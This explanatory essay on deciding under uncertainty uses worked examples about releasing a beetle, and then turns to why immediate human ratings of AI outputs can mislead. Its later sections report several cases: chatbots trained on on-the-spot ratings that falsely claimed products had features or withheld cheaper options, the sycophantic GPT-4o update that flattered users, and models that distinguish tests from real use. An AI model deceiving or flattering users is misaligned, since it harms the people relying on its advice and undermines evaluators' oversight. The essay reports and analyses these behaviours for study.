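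Psychologists have disagreed about how far to trust experienced people's intuition. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is skilled only when the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. They did not accept confidence as evidence of skill, since people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

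Central bankers get very little practice in this sense, whereas firefighters learn within minutes whether they have judged a fire correctly. A Fed governor who served a full 14-year term and waited 29 months for each rate change to take effect before making another would see only five complete results. People who rate AI answers on the spot may never see any results, as a later section describes.

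Doctors discover some mistakes within the hour, but they can miss others entirely, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis may go home and later see a different doctor. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 cases of wrong, missed or late diagnosis. Errors of thinking contributed to 74 of them. The most common was premature closure, in which the doctor stopped considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis.

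The reviewers knew how each case had ended, so the correct diagnosis may have seemed more obvious to them than it was to the doctors at the time. They also reviewed only known errors, so the sample excluded the many cases in which doctors settle on a diagnosis within minutes and are right. The study therefore doesn't show how often early closure leads to a mistake, or how much longer a doctor with a full waiting room should keep looking.

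## When is it better to wait, and when to act?

A doctor's confidence in a diagnosis should depend on the evidence, but her decision to treat or keep testing should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether further tests could change the treatment. She may be right to treat one patient at once and order more tests for another, even if she is 90% sure of both diagnoses.

Suppose weeds are choking a town's lake, and the council can release a foreign beetle that eats them. There is a 90% chance that the beetle eats nothing else, in which case the town gains $10 million. Otherwise it also attacks the crops on nearby farms, and the town loses $40 million. The beetles would breed, and nobody could ever remove them. In millions of dollars, the expected value of releasing them today is

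0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5

Releasing the beetle is better than leaving the lake alone, which is worth zero. But the council can also wait a year while a laboratory keeps the beetle in a sealed greenhouse with local crops and finds out for certain whether it is harmful.

### Free evidence

If the year's delay cost nothing, the council should order the test. It would release the beetle only if the test cleared it, so it would have a 90% chance of gaining $10 million and no chance of a loss. Its expected gain would be $9 million instead of $5 million.

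In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Let A be any of the available acts, e any result the evidence might show, and V(A|e) the expected value of the act given that result. Then

value of deciding now = max over A of Σ P(e) × V(A|e)

value of looking first = Σ P(e) × max over A of V(A|e)

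Someone who sees the result before deciding can choose the best act for that result, while someone who decides now must choose one act for all the possible results. The expected value of looking first is therefore at least as large as that of deciding now, and it is larger if some possible result would change the choice.

The theorem explains why evidence can be worth gathering even though, on average, it won't change one's confidence. The test is valuable because it lets the council act differently in the one case in ten where the beetle is harmful. A test that could only move the probability that the beetle is harmless to 85% or 95% would be worth nothing, since releasing the beetle is better than leaving the lake alone at any probability above 80%. Evidence is more likely to change a decision when the current probability is based on little evidence.

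Others saw this before Good. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) also credits L. J. Savage's 1954 work, and extends the result from facts learned for certain to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of an insect in poor light. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

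Good's theorem holds only if getting the information doesn't change what the available acts would achieve. For example, a man can peek at the guest list for his own surprise party without effort, but doing so spoils the party. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the usual statement of the theorem false.

### When waiting has a price

Suppose the weed spreads during the year of testing and this reduces the gain from a safe beetle to $8 million. Testing first is then worth 0.9 × $8 million = $7.2 million. This is less than $9 million but still more than the $5 million from releasing the beetle today.

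Suppose a supplier offers another strain of the beetle, which clears just as much weed but dies in the first frost. If it attacked the crops, the council would buy no more of it, so the damage would be limited to one summer and $10 million. Releasing this strain today has an expected value of 0.9 × $10 million − 0.1 × $10 million = $8 million, so the council should not wait for the test.

| | Release today | Test first |
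|---|---|---|
| Permanent strain (possible loss of 40) | 5 | 7.2 |
| Strain that dies in winter (possible loss of 10) | 8 | 7.2 |

The council's confidence is the same in both rows. The decision changes because it can undo one of the releases and not the other.

To find how much delay is worth accepting, let p be the probability that the beetle is safe, L the loss if it is harmful, and c the amount by which waiting reduces the gain. Waiting costs c if the beetle is safe and saves L if it is harmful, so testing first is better when

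p × c < (1 − p) × L, or c < L × (1 − p)/p

For the permanent strain, the council should wait for the test if the delay costs less than about $4.4 million of the gain (40 × 0.1/0.9), and release the beetle at once if it costs more. For the strain that dies in winter, the limit is about $1.1 million.

These figures assume that the test is perfect. If harm to crops takes time to develop, a harmful beetle might reveal itself within the year only with probability F. The council would then sometimes release a harmful beetle after a clean test, and testing first would be worth

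0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × (1 − F) × 40 = 3.2 + 4F

At F = 0.5 this is 5.2, barely better than releasing the permanent strain today, and at F = 0.2 it is 4, which is worse. The council would have delayed the release for a test too short to show much, so it should either plan a longer test, if the weed leaves time for one, or not wait at all.

### Steps that nobody can take back

Under a simple cost-benefit analysis, the council would release the permanent strain, because its expected value of 5 is above zero. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why this reasoning fails for permanent decisions, such as building on wild land. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument that year. If the council waits and the test clears the beetle, it can still release the beetle next year, but if it releases the beetle now and then learns that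 it is harmful, it can't undo the release.

Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If the council ignored the chance to learn during the year, it would value waiting at only 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 40 = 3.2. With that chance included, waiting is worth 7.2, so the quasi-option value is 4. The argument applies even to someone who cares only about the average result, so it does not depend on the council disliking risk.

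Waiting can also cause permanent losses. Suppose that in one more year the weed would wipe out a fish found only in this lake, and that the town values the fish at $3 million. Testing first is then worth 7.2 − 3 = $4.2 million, so the council should release even the permanent strain today. A council that followed the rule "when in doubt, don't act" would ignore the loss of the fish. Money spent on prevention may also be impossible to recover. The OECD notes that this happens when someone buys equipment that has only one use, and cites fishing fleets as the usual example. Arrow and Fisher's argument still holds, but the council has to count the permanent losses from both acting and waiting.

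### How much evidence is enough?

The same calculation shows how sure the council must be before it can skip the test. If the loss from waiting is 2, releasing the beetle today is better when p is above L/(L + 2). The threshold is 95% for the permanent strain and 83% for the one that dies in winter, so a council that is 90% sure can skip the test only for the strain that dies in winter.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, used this dependence to argue that science itself cannot be free of values. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. It has four premises and a conclusion:

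1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, in moral terms, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

In Rudner's example, we would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough. Even the significance level in an ordinary trial is a choice about how much evidence is enough, because it fixes how often the investigators are willing to be wrong.

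The argument goes further than the familiar point that scientists' values influence which topics they study. A critic can say that choosing a topic happens before the science begins, but can't say that about deciding whether to accept the result.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. Suppose a scientist must say whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single verdict would give one of the two the wrong advice. Using the strictest standard for everyone would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report a probability and let each user decide. Likewise, a biologist would tell the council "90%", and the council would compare this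 with 95% or 83%.

Rudner had foreseen this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 90%, he argued, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and must have judged the evidence for that figure strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he called this one of the most serious difficulties for his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

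In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion on practical grounds, partly by pointing to the format advisers have to use to report their results. Suppose a ministry's form has only three boxes, for low, moderate and high risk, and the biologist's evidence falls close to the line between two of them. To choose between them, she has to consider which mistake would be worse.

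Jeffrey's advice is good whenever a scientist can follow it, because people with different things at stake can all use the same honestly reported figure. But a figure such as 90% depends on judgements that its users may not see. When harms are delayed, the biologist must have assumed something about how long they take to appear, and the asbestos at Wittenoom showed how wrong such an assumption can be.

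### Evidence that comes only from acting

So far we have assumed that the council can learn about the beetle without releasing it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher similarly assumed that information about the consequences of development arrives with time, whatever anyone decides. But sometimes waiting brings no information. If no greenhouse can reproduce conditions around the lake, the council can learn what the beetle eats only by releasing it. Waiting a year then costs $2 million, and the council learns nothing. Waiting is worth 3.2, compared with 5 for releasing the permanent strain today.

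A small release may be better than either. Suppose the council first tries the beetle at a pond in an isolated valley, where a harmful beetle would destroy $2 million of crops and could not spread further. After a year, the council would know whether to use it in the lake. This plan is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2 = 7, almost as much as the greenhouse test. Companies that release an AI system in stages hope for a similar benefit.

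Acting does not automatically produce useful evidence, though. Doctors widely prescribed the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, but it took a trial with a placebo group to show that the drugs were killing patients. Similarly, a manager who wants to know how the job applicants he would normally reject would perform has to hire a few of them, preferably chosen at random.

### Collingridge's dilemma

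A step that looks reversible may become hard to reverse later. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this problem in a 1980 statement that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and those who benefit from it resist change.

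The beetle that dies in winter could become hard to give up in this way. Suppose it clears the weed from the lake, and over the next five years the town builds a marina and several hotels on the shore. In the sixth year, farmers discover that the beetle has been slowly killing their orchards. The council can still stop buying it, but the weed would return and ruin the hotels. If this raises the total loss from $10 million to $40 million, the original release was worth only $5 million, and the council should have tested the beetle first.

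The choice between waiting and acting depends on whether a technology's harms appear before people come to rely on it. A technology whose harms appear soon can be safer to try than one whose harms appear late, even if both are equally easy to withdraw on the first day.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's proposals for staying in control included keeping options open, choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. He also preferred systems of many small units to those that depend on a few very large ones. The council could follow this advice by keeping some of its weed-cutting boats in service after the beetle arrives. The boats would cost money every year and might never be needed, but they would let the town stop relying on the beetle without losing the lake to weeds.

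People also rarely start out completely ignorant. Collingridge thought they could avoid big mistakes by drawing on knowledge of similar decisions, even when they had no experience with the technology itself. The council might know nothing about this beetle, but it could look up how often imported insects have attacked crops elsewhere.

### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Governments face a version of this problem with AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". The report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, describes AI systems as rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Acting too early can lead to "entrenching ineffective interventions", but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts".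 The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

The case for acting early is strongest when a release is permanent. Publishing an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, is much like releasing the permanent beetle, because the developer cannot recall it afterwards. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily than those of other models.

Governments may also learn less than they hope by waiting for test results. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. They add that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities. A clean test result is then like a clean year in the greenhouse when F is well below 1 and unknown. Almost a billion people already use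 such systems for work and learning, which makes later changes harder.

In 2025, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies can relax the safeguards if they turn out to be unnecessary, but nobody could undo an attack.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait. A new law creates agencies, compliance departments and consultants, all of which may resist its repeal, so Collingridge's dilemma applies to regulation as much as to technology. The law may also fail to achieve its purpose. Developers used to improve their models largely by making them bigger and using more data and computing power in the initial training. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from refining models after initial training and from using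 more computing power when they run. A law that defined risky models only by the computing power used in initial training would have missed some of this progress.

Restrictions can also prevent people from gathering evidence that comes only from use, including evidence that a system is safe. And delay means losing benefits in healthcare, education and research, where AI already helps people.

These arguments support different timing for different measures. Governments have good reason to act early on measures that produce evidence and are easy to reverse, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. Such a rule burdens companies even if the systems turn out to be safe, but it gives governments better information for later decisions. A broad ban needs stronger grounds, because it would also stop people from gaining the experience that could show that the ban was a mistake.

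The exception is a harm that is both permanent and very large. If the permanent beetle could cost the town $400 million instead of $40 million, the council should wait for the greenhouse test even if the delay used up nearly all the gain. So two people can agree on the evidence about an AI system and on how likely it is to be dangerous, yet reasonably disagree about whether to wait, because one thinks the worst outcome would be ten times as bad as the other does.

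### Judging a decision after the outcome

Suppose ten towns each release a different kind of beetle without testing it first. The beetles can't be removed once released, and each has a 90% chance of being harmless. On average, nine towns gain $10 million and one loses $40 million. Voters will probably praise nine of the councils and blame the tenth, but all ten made the same mistake of choosing an option with an expected value of $5 million when testing first was worth $7.2 million.

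People tend to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Over all seven pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.7 points.

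The researchers had told the students to rate the quality of the thinking, and most of those they asked agreed that outcomes should not count. Seven of the last eight students agreed, but those seven still gave ratings that depended on the outcome. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, and all four had given higher ratings when it was good.

The students may have thought the physician knew something they did not, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result mattered even when he turned it down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

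Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the medical experiment with 692 people online. The entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies lists the replication as successful.

An outcome can still be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it does not know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey point out that it is reasonable to suspect bad decisions after a space shuttle accident, and investigators can then find out what the engineers had been told.

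The outcomes of many similar decisions can also show that the original probabilities were wrong. If four of the ten towns lost their crops, the 10% estimate would look doubtful, because if it were correct, four or more failures would happen only about one time in 80. An eleventh town should then use a higher estimate. Whether the first ten should have done so depends on what they knew at the time and what they could have learned by waiting a year.

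## What goes wrong when AI outputs are judged on the spot?

People usually rate an AI system's answer within minutes of reading it, before they have bought the television it recommended or relied on the code it wrote. Developers then use these ratings to train the next version, so raters' mistakes can affect everyone who uses it.

### How ratings shape a chat model

A chat model such as ChatGPT begins as a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers then train it to give answers that people prefer, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard procedure has three steps:

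1. People see two answers to the same request, or two whole conversations, and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. The chat model answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability

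e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. The procedure doesn't require anyone to find out what happened after the conversation.

### Foresight and hindsight

Readers know at once whether a joke is funny, but the quality of advice depends on its results, so someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict them. Such a rating is called foresight feedback. People give hindsight feedback after they have seen the consequences, real or simulated.

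An AI's answer can influence the user's prediction of the outcome. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about one that doesn't have it. Buying a television with 8K is worth 1 to her, buying one without it −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it says the television has 8K and she is 90% sure that this is true, she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 from buying it. She will probably rate the false answer higher, even though the television she takes home is worth −1 to her.

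Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the difference in two formulas. Let s be the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K, and z the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things turn out in that world for a customer who acts on z. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, z)

b(s | z) is the probability the customer assigns to s after the conversation, while P(s) comes from a source the conversation cannot affect. The customer's state of mind appears in U in both formulas because the chatbot influences what she buys. It also changes how likely a good result seems, but only in the first formula. Training on foresight ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for making customers too optimistic, which is a case of Goodhart's law.

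### The simulated shop

To see whether this happens in practice, Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise shoppers. In each round, a shop offers three products of the same kind. The model has a list of their prices and features, with some features marked as unspecified. The customer needs one particular feature but can't see the list, so she has to ask the model. She then buys one of the products or leaves.

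The researchers scored the customer's true utility as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid.

If two televisions have 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It visited two shops with different chatbots and chose the one with the better service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. In one version, the customer chose based only on the conversations. In the other, it first learned whether its purchase had the required feature. The researchers call this partial hindsight, because the customer learns nothing about the other products.

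The results for Llama-2-7B are below, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1.

| How the researchers trained the chatbot | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| On ratings after simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. Leaving the shop without buying anything scores 0, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. An average utility of −0.71 also means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed.

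One customer asked for the cheapest television with 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set and claimed it had 8K, although its list did not specify that set's resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set, which had 8K. The same pattern appeared when Llama-3-8B advised people on restaurants and online courses.

### Why a rough simulator can be enough

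A simulator that makes mistakes can still remove the reward for deceiving the customer, provided its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told her. Suppose that 20% of the time it wrongly reports that an unsuitable television has 8K. The false claim then earns an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 for telling the truth. The false claim would score higher only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time.

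Liang and colleagues tested this by using the chatbot's own small model as the simulator. It predicted outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, but the trained chatbot's utility was still positive, at 0.12.

Errors that are always in the same direction could do more damage. If a simulator treated every product from one brand as suitable, a chatbot could earn high ratings by steering customers to that brand. Training would then reward bad advice, even though the chatbot had no influence over the simulator.

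Customers can also miss consequences that the simulation doesn't show them. In one of the study's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, when a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, learned that its racks were adjustable, and never found out about the cheaper one. The scoring rule gives this purchase 0.81, so the chatbot scored fairly well by withholding information.

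A simulation can end too soon as well. Liang and colleagues consider consequences that unfold in steps, each counting for a fraction γ of the one before. They show that stopping after N steps leaves an error in the comparison of two chatbots of at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the best and the worst result of a single step. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 9R for a rating given at once, about R after 20 steps and about 0.05R after 50. A customer who learns only that her television has 8K doesn't know whether it will break down in its third year.

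A list of features gives the simulator everything it needs in the shop, but no such list exists for someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers or how to treat back pain. Both chatbots' models were small, and they were already old when Liang and colleagues published the study in the 2026 findings of a computational linguistics conference. The experiment shows that immediate ratings can teach a model to mislead people, but not how often this happens in commercial systems, whose developers combine such ratings with other signals.

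### The same test with people

The simulated customers seem to have behaved much like real ones. When 30 people judged each of ten shopping scenarios, the majority preferred the same shop as Llama-3.1-70B every time. But ten scenarios are too few to rule out that the majority and the model would disagree in up to about a quarter of cases.

The researchers also asked 200 people to shop with the help of Llama-3-8B. Half used a version trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and buyers then learned whether the product met their needs. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

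| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who saw only those would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Each person spent about five minutes on the study and nobody used a product long-term, so it shows how people react to learning a result rather than how they feel after a year of use.

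### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

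OpenAI had changed several things at once, including adding a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Early results favoured releasing the model. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users who enjoyed being flattered could make the model look better both in training and in the trial meant to check that training.

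Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but models did not have to pass a test for it before release. The company trusted the favourable figures over the testers' vague worry, which it later called "the wrong call".

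OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some volunteers try certain models early.

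This is the company's own early assessment, and it can't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. The flaw was fairly easy to notice, since the company found it within two days. But if a model gave slightly worse financial advice in a pleasant tone, users could keep rating it well until they saw the effect on their savings.

### Better practice, worse exams

People also make immediate judgements without giving ratings. For example, a teacher who sees students solving more problems with AI may conclude that they are learning more. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this conclusion in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, using OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023.

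In each 90-minute session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and took an exam without notes or computers. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The first group had only their books and notes. The second also had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

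*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the average scores, shown here out of 100 and adjusted for students' previous grades.

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but exam scores were about the same as without AI. Practice scores were a poor surrogate for learning because the chatbot could raise them by doing some of the students' work.

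GPT Base was also unreliable, answering the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. But its errors do not seem to explain the exam results. Students did much worse in practice on problems where GPT Base tended to make logical errors, but their scores on the matching exam problems were little affected. Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was that students asked for solutions instead of working them out.

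Students who had used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

The trial can't show whether the loss lasted, because the exam came in the same session as the practice. It also used GPT-4, and a newer model would make fewer mistakes. That might not help, though, because students can copy from an accurate chatbot just as easily. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning, but other researchers have not yet reviewed the paper.

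### Developers who felt faster

Experienced professionals can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied 16 programmers working on software projects that they had each contributed to for about five years (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

The developers listed 246 real tasks that took two hours on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The trial ran from February to June 2025. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

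Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the developers would think it had taken 80.

They gave the second estimate after the work was over, so they were not waiting for a late result. But nobody does the same task twice, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way, which could have corrected them. They were like a manager who never finds out how the applicants he rejected would have done.

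The slowdown itself may not apply to other people or newer tools. These developers knew their projects very well, and the projects had high standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes keeping some important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, and this problem became much worse. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the other developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

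Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. Suppose AI reduces the time a developer needs by 10% on half of her tasks and by 90% on the other half, and all of them would take equally long without it. If she submits only the first half, the trial will measure a time reduction of 10% instead of 50%. METR believes developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

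Surveys avoid this difficulty but bring back the earlier one, because they measure beliefs. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the reported gain in the value of the work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR could check the public work of two of the seven people with the most extreme answers, and was confident that both had overstated the value AI had added.

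### Faster code and later costs

A correct measurement of today's speed can still miss problems that appear later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) reports that open-source projects that adopted Cursor worked faster in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. The paper appeared in November 2025, so it doesn't cover 2026 models.

Complex code has more parts that affect one another, which makes later changes slower and riskier. Suppose a team completes 20 changes a month, and a new tool raises this to 26. A manager who evaluates the tool after its first month will see a gain of 30%. If the code then becomes so tangled that every change takes 40% longer, the team will complete fewer than 19 changes a month.

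Newer figures suggest that some problems can appear outside the user's own work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but the time colleagues spent reviewing changes, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. Because AI use was not randomly assigned, these figures can't show how much of the growth AI caused.

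### Trusting a model that agrees

People often have to decide how much to trust an AI without ever learning how accurate it has been. Lu and Yin studied this in 2021, before chat models were widely used, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. When people had no information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it agreed with them on the cases they felt sure about. The effect of this agreement changed once they learned how well the model did overall.

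People can catch many of a model's errors by asking it about things they already know, such as their own profession, but this tests the model on the questions where they need it least. A model that does well on easy cases may still do badly on hard ones.

Judging outputs on the spot also favours a model that flatters the user. Suppose someone feels sure of their answers to ten questions but is wrong about three. A perfectly accurate model will agree with them seven times, while one that repeats their opinion will agree ten times. Without feedback, the user will probably trust the second model more.

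### When an immediate rating is enough

Immediate ratings work well when readers can see the quality of an answer at once. A reader can tell whether an explanation is clear or a reply is rude, and no later event will change that judgment.

Complaints may deserve more trust than praise. OpenAI still describes the thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user who complains that a chatbot ignored the question has already seen the fault, but a user who praises its investment advice is predicting that the advice will turn out well.

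Immediate ratings can also be informative about a model that was not trained on them, so developers could use them to monitor such a model. In the study with 200 people, immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but showed no significant relation to it for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

Hindsight feedback has its own weakness, outcome bias. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people to pay $100 for insurance against a loss of $10,000 that has a 5% chance of happening. The advice is worth $400 to each of them on average. But about 95 will have paid and had no loss, and if they all press thumbs-down a year later, training on those ratings will teach the chatbot to stop recommending insurance.

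## What can justify trust in an AI output before its consequences are known?

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to insure a house has to decide before knowing whether it will burn down, so they must judge the advice on other evidence. How good that evidence can be depends on the kind of output. A computer can check some proofs completely. For most other outputs, people have to rely on the system's past results, on experts who check a sample, or on a trial with a few users, and each of these misses some errors that appear only later.

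### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof is valid or invalid from the day someone writes it, but experts can take months to find out which. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After experts had commented, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

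Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can remove most of this delay. In Lean, the theorem and its proof are code, and a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. If the code contains no placeholders for missing steps and no extra axioms, the theorem as written in Lean is true, barring a fault in the checker. This holds no matter who wrote the proof or how often they have been wrong before.

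On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

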